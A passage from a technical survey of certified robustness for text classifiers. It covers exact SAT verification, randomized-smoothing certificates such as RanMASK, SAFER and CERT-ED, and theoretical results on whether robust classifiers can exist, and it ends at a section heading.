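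Because coordinate descent needs no gradient, training could directly minimize the number of texts that the network fails to certify, rather than the number it misclassifies. The final threshold would still be easy to find by trying midpoints, using the lowest possible total for each positive text and the highest for each negative one. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### Exact answers and what they cost

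A binarized network permits exact proofs because its arithmetic reduces to logic. Its weights are +1 or −1, so a hidden unit effectively counts how many of its inputs agree with its weights and compares the count with a threshold. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) showed how to write a whole network of this kind, without approximation, as a formula with yes-or-no variables. A standard program called a SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true, which would describe an allowed input that the network mislabels. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the network is robust for the original input.

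Early versions were slow. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) built a solver that handles the counts directly, which made it more than 100 times faster than an unmodified one. They also trained networks with many zero weights, spread evenly between layers, to make the formulas easier to solve. Their system verified image networks 338 to 2,440 times faster than the best exact method for ordinary networks of the same design, usually with similar proven accuracy. The networks were small, and one trained on CIFAR10 without a defence reached only 55% clean accuracy.

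Exactness matters because verification programs can be wrong. Jia and Rinard point out that exact methods for ordinary networks ignore rounding errors, and that researchers have found adversarial examples for networks these methods had declared robust. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that tools in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly reached incorrect conclusions, and recommends that a tool also produce a proof that a separate program can check. Without one, a report that no misclassified input exists could be the result of a bug.

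The averaged sign network lacks some of these advantages. Its weights can take any value, so its units don't reduce to simple counts. The integer program described earlier for attacking it would also give exact certificates if the solver finished.

No method is likely to be fast for every network. In their 2022 paper on word substitutions, Yang and colleagues report that finding the misclassified text with the fewest swaps is NP-hard, and that counting all the misclassified texts is at least as hard. Proving that there are none is in coNP, a class whose hardest problems also have no known fast solution. These results describe the worst cases, so particular texts can still be easy, as the example above was.

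One response is to compute upper and lower limits instead of the exact answer, as La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) do in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*. They bound the safe radius, which is how far chosen words can move in vector space before the label changes. Any misclassified text that a search finds gives an upper limit, and a calculation similar to the interval method gives a lower one. In their illustration, replacing "strange" with "odd" is provably safe because "odd" falls inside the lower limit, but "timeless" falls between the limits, so the method can't establish whether it is safe.

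For some IMDB texts, La Malfa and colleagues proved that replacing any one word with any other word in the vocabulary would leave the label unchanged. Keeping the same label seems reasonable for a long review with many signs of the writer's opinion, but it would be a fault for a sentence whose verdict depends on one adjective.

Another response is to estimate what share of a text's variants are misclassified. Yang and colleagues sample variants at random and calculate that about 740 are enough to estimate this share within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Attacks on BERT succeeded on at least 89.7% of IMDB reviews, changing 4.5 words on average. Yet in more than 90% of the substitution sets, a random variant had over a 90% chance of being classified correctly. The estimate can therefore help predict accidental errors, but it can't replace a certificate against an attacker.

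### What the list leaves out

An attacker can use synonyms that aren't on the defender's list. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences assume both sides share the same synonyms. A longer list covers more attacks, but it also widens the boxes and lengthens the chains, so fewer texts get certificates or the classifier loses more accuracy. The proof also covers any faulty synonyms on the list.

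Word-for-word lists also exclude additions and deletions. Jia and colleagues leave both to future work, and the growth-bound papers cover only texts of fixed length. Additions are a serious problem for SCD01. If someone adds 50 words to a 200-word review, those words make up a fifth of the new average, and a certificate for the original 200 doesn't limit their effect. A certificate could cover a fixed number of additions from a short list by assuming the most damaging word each time. If the attacker may add any word in the vocabulary, the worst case would probably be too bad to certify much.

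SCD01 ignores word order, so its label is provably the same for every reordering of a text. It therefore gives "The acting is good, not bad" and "The acting is bad, not good" the same label, although their meanings are opposite. No classifier built on a plain average can label both correctly, because the two sentences have the same average.

A paraphrase can change the words, their order and the length of the text at once. Jones and colleagues say that their encodings are harder to combine with inserted sentences and rearranged syntax than with synonyms. A certificate for word-for-word swaps would not have covered the longer, restructured claims in the rewriting attack on fact-checking systems.

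## Proofs that rest on randomly altered copies of the text

Interval bounds get looser with every layer, so they prove little about a network as large as BERT. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the classifier on each copy and takes the label with the most votes. If an attacker who changes a few words can affect only a limited share of the copies, a large enough majority guarantees that the label stays the same. The proof depends on the random alteration, so it does not cover the sign-activation ensembles, whose members all vote on the same text.

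### Hiding most of the words

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, replace randomly chosen words with blanks. Their method, RanMASK, suits BERT and similar models, which learn language partly by filling in blanks. They also train the classifier on texts with blanks, so that it learns to classify from the few words that remain.

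Suppose a review has 20 words, each copy leaves four of them visible, and the attacker changes two. Now put blanks in the same places in the original and the altered review. If the blanks cover both changed words, the two copies are identical and get the same vote. The chance of this is

C(18,4) / C(20,4) = 3,060 / 4,845 ≈ 0.63,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. In the other 37% of copies, at least one changed word is visible, and the proof assumes that the attacker wins all of these votes. If more than 50 + 37 = 87% of the original's copies vote "positive", more than half will still do so after the attack.

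The same calculation gives the majority needed for other cases:

| Visible words out of 20 | One word changed | Two words changed | Three words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 78% |
| 4 | 70% | 87% | impossible |
| 10 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Hiding more words makes the proof easier but gives the classifier less information. On AG's News, RanMASK had 96.2% clean accuracy with 40% of the words hidden, and at least half of the texts had a certificate for one changed word. With 90% hidden, clean accuracy was 91.1% and the certificates covered five changed words. On SST-2, clean accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden, where the certificates covered two changed words. With 90% hidden, the classifier was no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues explain that the sentiment of a sentence often depends on a few words, which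 are usually among those hidden, whereas a news story contains many clues to its topic.

The attacker may put anything in the changed positions, including misspellings and words that aren't on any synonym list. This removes a serious weakness of the certificates in the previous section, but it also allows the attacker to replace a word with its opposite, such as "superb" with "dreadful", which should change the label.

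### A shortcut that weakens the guarantee

The calculation above assumes that the attacker can take away a "positive" vote from every copy that shows a changed word. But some of those copies may have voted "negative" to begin with. Zeng and colleagues therefore use a smaller bound on the fall in the correct label's share of the votes, from p(x) for the original to p(x') for the altered text:

p(x) − p(x') ≤ βΔ.

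Δ is the chance that a changed word is visible (0.37 in the example). Among the copies where one is visible, β is the share that the classifier labelled correctly before the change. The proof is valid if β is measured for the words the attacker changes. The defender doesn't know which words those will be, so RanMASK uses p(x) instead, because the two were close when Zeng and colleagues chose the positions at random. This substitution lowers the majority needed in the example from 87% to 79%.

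But attackers don't choose positions at random, so the shortcut can fail. Suppose 63% of the copies hide both "superb" and "gripping", and 70% of those vote "positive". All the other copies show at least one of the words and vote "positive" too. The "positive" share is then 81%, enough for a certificate under the shortcut. If an attacker replaces both words and every copy that shows a replacement votes "negative", the "positive" share falls to 0.63 × 0.70 = 44%, and the label flips. The strict calculation would not have given a certificate.

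So not all of RanMASK's reported figures are proofs, though many of the texts may also pass the strict test. For a 43-word news item with four visible words, a guarantee against five changed words requires 84% of the votes with the approximation and 90% without it. *MaskPure* (2024), a later masking defence, uses the same approximation and reports certificates for at most two changed words on AG's News. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to the models that rank search results.

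### What the confidence level covers

A computer could classify all 4,845 copies in the 20-word example and count the vote exactly. A 200-word review with 20 visible words has about 1.6 × 10^27 possible copies, so the defender has to estimate the vote from a sample. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 copies and a 95% confidence level. If the classifier labels 4,500 of them "positive", the calculation uses a lower limit of about 89% instead of the observed 90%. A text that doesn't meet the condition then has at most a 5% chance of getting a certificate from a lucky sample.

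The certificate applies to the majority vote among all possible copies, but a working service classifies only a sample of them. If an attack reduces the correct label's share of all copies to 52%, the certificate still holds, but a vote among 100 sampled copies would give the wrong label about three times in ten, and a vote among 1,000 about one time in ten. An attacker who can submit the same text repeatedly may eventually get the wrong label.

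As with interval certificates, a certified label may be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate.

### Drawing random synonyms

SAFER, the method Ye and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces words at random instead of hiding them. Each word has a pool of up to 100 related words, and every copy takes one word from the pool at each position. If an attacker swaps "superb" for "splendid" and their pools share 95 of 100 words, the random draws for the two versions can match 95% of the time. After three such swaps, the draws can match at all three positions 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time, so no label's share of the votes can change by more than 14 percentage points. With two labels, a label that starts with more than 64% of the votes therefore keeps its majority.

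Ye and colleagues allow the attacker to swap every word. If the pools for each swapped pair overlapped by only 95%, 100 swaps would leave less than a 1% chance of a complete match, which would ruin the proof. The method works because many pools are identical. If a chain of synonyms connects no more than 100 words, every word in that group has the whole group as its pool. Swapping one for another then has no effect on the vote, much as if they shared a code. Only words in larger groups weaken the proof, because each one's pool contains just the 100 nearest members of its group.

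The size of the pools matters a great deal. These are the results for a convolutional network on IMDB:

| Maximum pool size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

In the same tests, the best interval method certified 79.7%. SAFER could also use BERT, which raised its certified accuracy to 87.35%. TextFooler had reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy to 20.1%. On a collection of Amazon reviews, SAFER certified only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for the best interval method.

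Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, gave close synonyms a higher chance of being randomly drawn than distant ones. With BERT on IMDB, this raised certified accuracy from SAFER's 86.4% to 89.6% for small synonym sets and from 75.8% to 78.8% for large ones. A third method, CISS, reached 84.0% on the large sets. Zhang and colleagues took 100,000 samples per text, for 99.9% confidence.

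### Covering added and deleted words

Randomly blanking out words or replacing them with synonyms does not protect against a spammer who adds good words to a message. Text-CRS tries to cover additions, deletions and reordering by shuffling the words and either adding random noise to their vectors or deleting some of them. For additions, it reports 90.8% certified accuracy with BERT on IMDB, almost the same as the ordinary model's 91.5% accuracy on unaltered text.

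But these certificates limit how far the words and their vectors move, not how many words an attacker adds or removes. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) show in *CERT-ED* how much this matters. Suppose an attacker deletes the first word of a 40-word text. The other 39 words each move up one place, and a blank moves 39 places to the end, for a total of 78. Even with a unanimous vote, the certificate covers at most 40 places, so it can't guarantee the label against one deletion at an arbitrary position, though a deletion near the end may fall within the limit. Additions have the same problem.

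Huang and colleagues' own method deletes each word with a fixed probability, say 90%, and closes the gaps. If an attacker replaces r words, the random deletions remove all of them with probability 0.9^r, and the remaining text could equally have come from the original. Each label's share can therefore change by at most 1 − 0.9^r. The top label keeps its place if

(top share − runner-up's share) > 2(1 − 0.9^r).

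For five changes and two labels, this means a majority of about 91%. An added word can disappear from the copy in the same way, whereas replacing it with a blank would still leave the text one position longer.

Huang and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst case for this bound, so a certificate for r replacements covers any r edits, whether replacements, additions or deletions. At a 90% deletion rate, even a unanimous vote can certify at most six edits, because 0.9^7 is below one half.

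The CERT-ED paper compares its method with RanMASK on five text collections, two of which, LUN and SatNews, are for detecting unreliable news. The number after each accuracy is the median number of changes the guarantee covers, counting word replacements for RanMASK and edits of any kind for CERT-ED.

| Collection (average words) | Ordinary model | RanMASK | CERT-ED | Seconds per text, RanMASK → CERT-ED |
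|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (38) | 94.8% | 93.9%, 2 | 93.3%, 2 | 4.0 → 2.4 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 | 13.3 → 3.3 |
| Spam emails (228) | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 | 13.9 → 3.3 |
| LUN (270) | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 | 14.6 → 4.8 |
| SatNews (385) | 94.2% | 90.1%, 7 | 92.1%, 8 | 17.8 → 5.8 |

The accuracies use the masking or deletion rate that suited each collection, between 80% and 95%, while the times are all for 90%. Certifying each text meant running 5,000 altered copies through the classifier on a powerful graphics processor. CERT-ED is faster because its copies are shorter, but it would still take about 55 minutes to certify 1,000 IMDB reviews. Jia and colleagues' interval method took five seconds, but on a much smaller network.

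This kind of certificate suits spam filtering. With a 95% deletion rate, CERT-ED kept 97.8% accuracy and guaranteed its classification against a median of ten edits per email. A spammer can still exceed the guaranteed number of edits by adding more words typical of legitimate email, as in Lowd and Meek's attack on naive Bayes.

Counting edits works less well for film reviews. Adding "not" to "this is a good film" is a single edit, but it should change the label. Rewriting also uses up the allowed edits quickly, because moving one word counts as a deletion and an addition. "An enjoyable thriller" is four edits away from "the movie was good", which has only four words.

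### Why attacks and certificates give different figures

When an attack makes only changes that the certificate covers, accuracy after the attack is usually higher than certified accuracy, partly because the attack can miss the worst allowed text. The proof also counts every copy that shows a changed word as a lost vote, whereas a real synonym may not change most of those votes. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone, so narrowing the gap would require more information about the network.

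Most attacks aren't limited to the certified number of changes, though. With 90% of the words hidden, RanMASK certified more than half of the AG's News texts against changes to five words. BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacements, still reduced accuracy to 41.1%. It presumably changed more than five words in some of the certified texts, although RanMASK's shortcut may also have certified texts that weren't robust.

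What the attacker sees can matter even more. Zeng and colleagues ran TextFooler on AG's News against two versions of each defence. One chose the label by counting votes, and the other averaged the underlying scores of all the copies. Accuracy after the attack was:

| Defence | Counting votes | Averaging scores |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6% | 26.1% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 68.6% | 13.2% |

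An ordinary BERT scored 5.6%. In the last row, the voting version with 5% of the words hidden looks stronger than the one with 90% hidden, even though hiding 5% certifies almost nothing. Nearly all its copies agree, so TextFooler stops making progress, as may have happened against the sign ensembles.

The 26.1% doesn't disprove SAFER's certificates, which apply to the version that counts votes. But it shows that a high score under TextFooler is weak evidence that a voting defence is robust. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging the scores in robustness tests, even though counting votes may be more useful in practice.

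Slow defences can also look strong because attacks on them run out of time. Huang and colleagues counted any attack that took longer than ten minutes as a failure. On SatNews, every attempt by Clare, an attack that can add words as well as replace them, ran out of time against both defences, so CERT-ED's 93.2% accuracy under that attack was just its accuracy on unaltered text. TextFooler was a more useful test on IMDB, where CERT-ED kept 54.0% accuracy, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary model.

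### Large language models

Because smoothing needs only a model's answers, a defender can apply it to a commercial language model without seeing its weights. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with ChatGPT-3.5, which was several generations old by then. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The program then makes 1,000 copies by hiding some of these words at random and filling the gaps with synonyms. It keeps the largest group of copies with similar meanings and counts the model's answers for them.

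The table shows the average number of changed words covered. SelfDenoise is an earlier method that uses a language model to fill the gaps, and GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems.

| Method | SST-2 | AG's News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was also about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, mainly because it looks up synonyms instead of generating them with a language model. In separate tests on AG's News with Vicuna, an open model, the TextBugger attack succeeded 29.8% of the time against CluCERT, compared with 47.1% against RanMASK.

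The certificates are much less well supported than the attack results. They cover changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, and a single edit could make the language model keep a different set of words. CluCERT also reuses RanMASK's shortcut, but states it explicitly as an assumption that the model's vote is roughly independent of whether a changed word is visible.

Filling the gaps creates a further difficulty, because the proof requires that hiding a changed word removes its influence, so that the copies of the original and altered text match. In the paper's example, each gap gets a word similar to the one it replaced. If the attacker changed "superb" to "dreadful", the program may fill the gap with "excellent" in one copy and "awful" in the other. Choosing the largest group of copies could also select different groups for the original and the altered text.

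In arithmetic problems, a certificate guaranteeing the same answer after any one-word change would be undesirable, because changing "seven apples" to "nine apples" usually changes the right answer. A useful certificate would have to exclude numbers from the allowed changes or require the answer to change with them.

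## Theorems on whether a robust classifier can exist

A certificate applies to one classifier and one text. Theorists have also studied what any classifier could achieve. Their results address whether a robust classifier exists, whether a training procedure can find it from a limited number of examples, and whether anyone can train, run or attack it with a realistic amount of computing.

A robust classifier is easy to show to exist in two cases. If the attacker can only swap words within a finite list of synonyms, an encoder that gives them all the same code makes the classifier robust by construction, though it may not be accurate. If the attacker can only use rewritings that leave the correct label unchanged, the function that gives every text its correct label is robust by definition. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019)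 makes this point about images, where a human viewer is already a robust classifier. People do make mistakes, and volunteers in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues mislabelled 11% of unaltered reviews. Still, no theorem can show that every conceivable function fails the fourth standard, correctness on every rewriting that keeps the meaning, because the function that gives correct labels meets it. An impossibility theorem must therefore restrict the classifier or give the attacker more freedom.

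### Mistakes close to almost every text

The best-known negative theorems assume an attacker with more freedom. They use concentration of measure, the fact that when points have many independent coordinates, almost all of them are close to any set that isn't very small.

Coin tosses show why. Suppose a classifier of sequences of 215 coin tosses is wrong whenever 98 or fewer land heads, which happens about 11% of the time. Half of all sequences have at most 107 heads, so turning over at most nine coins makes the classifier wrong on any of these. Turning over at most 26 is enough for about 99% of all sequences, because the number of heads is rarely far from the average.

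Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, show that something similar holds for a set of mistakes of any shape. Suppose a text has n words, each drawn independently of the others, and a classifier mislabels a share ε of all texts. By an inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand, the share of texts that an attacker can turn into mistakes by changing at most b words is at least

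1 − exp(−b²/n) / ε.

For a fixed error rate, b therefore needs to grow only in proportion to √n, which is about 15 for a 215-word review. But this ignores the constants. With an error rate of 10% and 15 changes, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. Solving it for b gives the number of changes that is certain to be enough:

| Words in the text | Error rate | For half of all texts | For 99% of texts |
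|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 8 | 12 |
| 215 | 10% | 26 | 39 |
| 215 | 1% | 34 | 45 |
| 885 | 10% | 52 | 79 |

Making the classifier ten times more accurate adds only eight words to the 26. For 20-word sentences the result is weak, because an attacker who changes eight words has rewritten 40% of the sentence.

The theorem doesn't explain why real attacks succeed. TextFooler fooled BERT by replacing about 13 words in an average IMDB review with near-synonyms, whereas the theorem assumes the attacker can use any word that could occur in each position. BERT was much easier to fool than concentration alone would make it.

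The altered text may also deserve a different label. Mahloujifar and colleagues count a mistake when the classifier's answer differs from the correct label of the altered text. The inequality applies to any division of texts into two groups, so if half of all texts are negative, at least half of the positive ones are within 22 word changes of a negative one. This holds for the labels a classifier gives, so a certificate against 22 arbitrary changes could cover at most half of the texts the classifier calls positive. It also holds for the correct labels, so 22 arbitrary changes would often be enough to turn praise into criticism.

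The theorem therefore applies to the third standard only for certificates that allow any replacement word, not for those limited to synonym lists. The certificates based on random masking and deletion typically covered between two and ten changes, well below the theorem's limit. The theorem doesn't apply to the fourth standard, because its attacker need not preserve the meaning.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a version that applies even to a classifier with no errors on natural data. They treat an image as n numbers between 0 and 1 and choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. With probability at least

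1 − 2U exp(−b²/n),

a random image from the class is either misclassified already or gets another label after a change to at most b pixels. U measures how tightly the class is packed. It is 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images and grows as the class becomes more concentrated. If U is large enough, the formula guarantees nothing.

Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how change is measured. They also point out that a classifier could escape the theorem by answering "don't know" for most of the space. But an attacker could still do damage by pushing ordinary images into the "don't know" region.

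### Why a review is not a string of independent words

If people drew each word of a review independently, the share of favourable words would be nearly the same in every review, and almost all reviews would be borderline. Real reviewers usually have an opinion before they start writing, so the words in a review tend to express the same sentiment.

Suppose a review has 215 words and, once the writer's opinion is fixed, each word independently has a 70% chance of supporting it. A positive review then has about 150 favourable words and a negative one about 65. A classifier that goes by the majority misclassifies fewer than one review in 100 million, and an attacker has to change about 43 words in a typical positive review to fool it. The theorem applies within each class because the words there are independent, but its guarantee is of little use to an attacker when the classifier makes so few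 mistakes. Real reviews don't fit this model as neatly, and in some the opinion depends on a single sentence.

The theorem guarantees even less when reviews must be grammatical and make sense. Suppose that only 100 of the 50,000 words in a dictionary could plausibly come next at each point in a review. Only one in 500^215 strings of 215 words would then be a plausible review. The inequality behind Shafahi and colleagues' bound also holds for word strings, but U would be at least 500^215, so the formula would guarantee nothing even if the attacker could change every word.

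Length itself is not the problem either. Shafahi and colleagues consider enlarging pictures of digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. The larger pictures have many more coordinates, but the best possible robustness stays the same once the allowed change is scaled to the picture's size. A long review that keeps repeating its verdict is similar, because it has more words but not proportionally more independent choices.

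Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues checked the assumption on real images in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). They shrank photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures to several sizes, then estimated the volume of a box around each class. When each image consisted of n numbers, the volume was about exp(−λn). For the seed photographs, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The classes were therefore packed far too tightly for Shafahi and colleagues' theorem to guarantee anything, since the share it guaranteed fell below zero.

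The estimate is rough because the researchers had to generate at least 30,000 varied copies per class from a few hundred or a few thousand originals. It also doesn't show that robust classifiers exist for these images. Pal and colleagues, whose earlier work the paper describes, proved that a robust classifier requires at least one tightly packed class. Proving that a robust classifier exists also requires the classes to be well separated, which is very hard to check on real images.

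Yet larger images were easier to attack. As images grew from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the average squared change per pixel that an attack needed to succeed 90% of the time fell by a factor of about 6 for food pictures and more than 20 for AI-generated ones. This was true even of the most robust of the 16 models at each size, although some of the 16 were adversarially trained. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the data or the design of neural networks. If it is the design, better classifiers could exist but would still have to be found.

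### Learning a robust rule from examples

Learning theory studies how many random examples a learner needs to choose a good rule from a given class, such as all networks of a given design. This number depends on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. If d is finite, a limited number of examples is enough, whatever the distribution of the data.

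Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, extend this to a setting with an attacker. The learner gets ordinary examples and knows which rewritings of each text the attacker may use. A new text counts as an error if the classifier mislabels any allowed rewriting of it. They prove that every class with finite VC dimension is learnable in this sense, whatever rewritings are allowed. The learner's error can come as close as desired to that of the most robust rule in the class, but the learner must sometimes produce a rule from outside the class.

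A small example, adapted from their proof, shows why. Take six positive reviews, each with its own set of allowed rewritings. Every rule in the class labels all six reviews correctly but mislabels one rewriting of each of two reviews. There are 15 rules, one for each pair of reviews. Only four of the six reviews will ever appear in practice, so the rule whose errors are on rewritings of the other two is perfectly robust.

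A learner who has seen two of the four reviews can avoid rules with flaws on those two, but six rules remain. Five of them fail on a review that will appear, and the learner can't tell which one is right. The rule "always positive" would be robust on all six reviews, but it isn't in the class. More examples would solve this small case, so the theorem uses a class that combines infinitely many larger cases. This class has a VC dimension of at most one, yet no number of examples is enough. Standard robust training, which picks the network with the fewest robust errors on the training data, can therefore fail however much data it has.

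The 2019 method sometimes needed a number of examples exponential in d. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reduced this to the number needed for ordinary learning, up to a constant. If the class contains a perfectly robust rule, the number of examples for a robust error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

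A single threshold unit on averaged 200-number word vectors has a d of at most 201. Reaching a robust error of 1% with 99% confidence would then take roughly 20,000 texts, times an unspecified constant. If no rule in the class is perfectly robust, the denominator becomes ε², and the guarantee is only that the learned rule's robust error comes within ε of the best rule's.

Their method keeps each training example with probability one half and finds the rule with the fewest robust errors on the examples kept. It repeats this with other random subsets and lets the resulting rules vote. When a perfectly robust rule exists, a rule trained on an example gets all of that example's allowed rewritings right, so the vote can fail on an example only if many of the rules trained without it share an error. A class of limited flexibility can produce only a limited number of error patterns, and Hanneke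 and Shaeiri prove that such shared errors occur for at most 60d examples, regardless of the size of the training set. The final classifier combines these votes over training sets of different sizes.

A vote of eight networks such as SCD01 is also a rule outside its members' class. But the theorem doesn't apply to this vote, because Xue and Roshan trained the members on ordinary texts without searching the allowed rewritings.

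These theorems concern the third standard. If the allowed rewritings of a text x are the substitution set S(x), a robust error of 1% means that the classifier labels every rewriting in S(x) correctly for 99% of texts. The theorems don't show which texts these are, so a user who needs assurance about a particular text still needs a certificate. Applying the theorems to the fourth standard would require giving the learner a list of every rewriting that keeps the meaning, which nobody can write. A given class of networks may also contain no robust classifier.

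### The computing time for robust learning

Even with enough examples, the computation can be infeasible. The voting method must repeatedly find the rule with the fewest robust errors, and this search is NP-hard for a single sign unit even without an attacker. Hanneke and Shaeiri also describe a concurrent paper by Montasser, who found that the same number of examples is enough in the perfectly robust case. He also proved that, for some classes, a learner that relies on such searches must run a number of them proportional to a second measure of complexity, which can be exponential in d.

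Garg and colleagues cite constructed learning problems in which no efficient training method can produce a robust classifier, even though one may exist. The proofs assume that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. Because the learning problems are artificial, they show that a robust classifier can exist but be impossible to learn efficiently, without establishing that this is true for film reviews.

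Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), however, show in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in one mathematically convenient case. They assume that each input is a list of d independent numbers from a bell curve (d is not the VC dimension here), and that an attacker can move an input by a distance of at most r. They consider classification rules for which, at every distance r, the chance that an input falls within r of the boundary is at most Kr. Their algorithm produces a classifier whose error is within ε of the best such rule's, and the fraction of inputs within r of its boundary is at most a constant multiple of Kr.

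The algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels. Ideally, it would also limit how much the polynomial varies within distance r of each input, but computing that variation exactly is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues therefore add an extra input that represents distance and require the polynomial to change at least as fast with distance as with any movement of the original inputs. After some smoothing, this gives usable bounds on the variation.

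Ignoring constants and logarithms, the running time is about d^(K²/ε²) when r is small. With 200 inputs, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 200^100, or about 10^230 steps. Theorists call this efficient because the exponent doesn't grow with d, but no computer could carry out that many steps. Most of the running time isn't due to robustness, since a known lower bound gives nearly the same exponent for a broad family of algorithms that aim only for accuracy.

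The result agrees with the concentration theorems, even though the bell-curve distribution is one of their standard examples. If a classifier has a 10% error rate on inputs from this distribution, at least half of all inputs are within a distance of about 1.3 of a misclassified input. Lange and colleagues' guarantee is useful at much smaller distances, and it is relevant to the third standard for small changes to a list of numbers. Averaged word vectors are also lists of numbers, but the guarantee would cover them only if they followed the bell-curve distribution, and there is no reason to expect that of language.

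### Mistakes that exist but are too hard to find

A defender may not need to eliminate every mistake if no attacker can find one in a reasonable time. Encryption works this way. An attacker could in principle try every key, but nobody has enough computing power to do so.

Garg and colleagues proved that the same can happen in classification. They start with any classifier that is accurate but easy to fool, and add a digital signature to each input. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The new classifier labels the text as before if the signature is valid, and otherwise reports tampering.

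An attacker who swaps "superb" for "splendid" now needs a valid signature for the new text. An attacker with limited computing power can't feasibly forge one without breaking the signature scheme, so their success rate is essentially no higher than the classifier's ordinary error rate. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible signature until one works. Because the signature is short, the altered input still counts as a small change, and this attacker succeeds at least as often as against the original classifier.

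Garg and colleagues also had to avoid giving the classifier information that a learner wouldn't have, so they create a new pair of keys for every input and attach the public key. To stop an attacker from replacing the public key, they store it in an error-correcting code, which lets the classifier recover it after a limited number of changes. In a second construction, the classifier must choose one of two labels and can't report tampering. Attackers with limited computing power almost never succeed against it, while those with unlimited computing power succeed about half the time.

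This guarantee falls between the second and third standards. It covers every efficient attack, including those not yet invented, but it isn't a certificate because misclassified inputs still exist. It also depends on the security of the signatures. Garg and colleagues prove that any such gap between limited and unlimited attackers requires problems in NP that are hard in typical cases. This is a stronger requirement than worst-case hardness, which Yang and colleagues proved for finding the fewest word swaps. Attackers still fool BERT on most reviews despite that worst-case hardness.

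Signatures help only if somebody trustworthy signs the text before the attacker gets it. A review site could sign each review on arrival and detect later changes. But spammers write their own messages, so before anyone signs a message, they can choose a version that gets through the filter.

Computational hardness also can't protect a classifier in the idealised model where a text's words are independent. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that in this model an attacker can find small changes that cause an error in polynomial time, provided that the classifier's error rate isn't negligible. The result doesn't apply to signed inputs, because the signature depends on the rest of the input and so the parts aren't independent.

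### When the attacker may send anything

All the theorems above start from an original text, but many spammers have no original to preserve. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) let the attacker send a batch of any inputs. The defender answers them and may flag those that look suspicious. The attacker wins if many of the answers are wrong and the flags appear about as often as they would on ordinary inputs.

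A transferable attack is a single procedure that beats every defender using less than a certain amount of computation. An adversarial defence is a single published model, with a rule for flagging inputs, that withstands every attacker under a limit of this kind. It isn't obvious that one of them must exist, since each attack might fail against some defender even if no single defender stops them all.

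Gluch and colleagues prove that either a successful attack or a successful defence exists for every classification task that can be learned in somewhat fewer than √S computing steps. Building it takes about S steps, and it works against all opponents who use far fewer than √S steps. If S is a trillion, √S is a million, so the winning side needs a very large advantage in computing.

Even then, the guarantees are weak. With one choice of constants, there is either a successful attack or a partial defence. The attack causes errors on at least 10% of its inputs, and the flag rate on those inputs differs from the ordinary rate by at most one percentage point. The defence keeps errors to at most 25%, unless the flag rate on the attacker's inputs differs from the ordinary rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. Detecting such a small difference would take a very large number of inputs.

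The theorem also doesn't establish which case applies to a given task. Gluch and colleagues use public-key encryption to construct a task with a transferable attack, and show that some simple classes have a defence. Nobody has shown which case applies to spam filtering or classifying film reviews. For those tasks, the theorem shows only that a defence meeting a version of the second standard exists if there is no transferable attack.

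For tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, they construct a case with neither a transferable attack nor a fixed defence when the computing advantage is just below quadratic. A defender can succeed in this case by doing extra computation after seeing the attacker's inputs. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and doesn't apply to classifiers, which have one correct label for each text.

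## What evidence a claim of "fool-proof" would need

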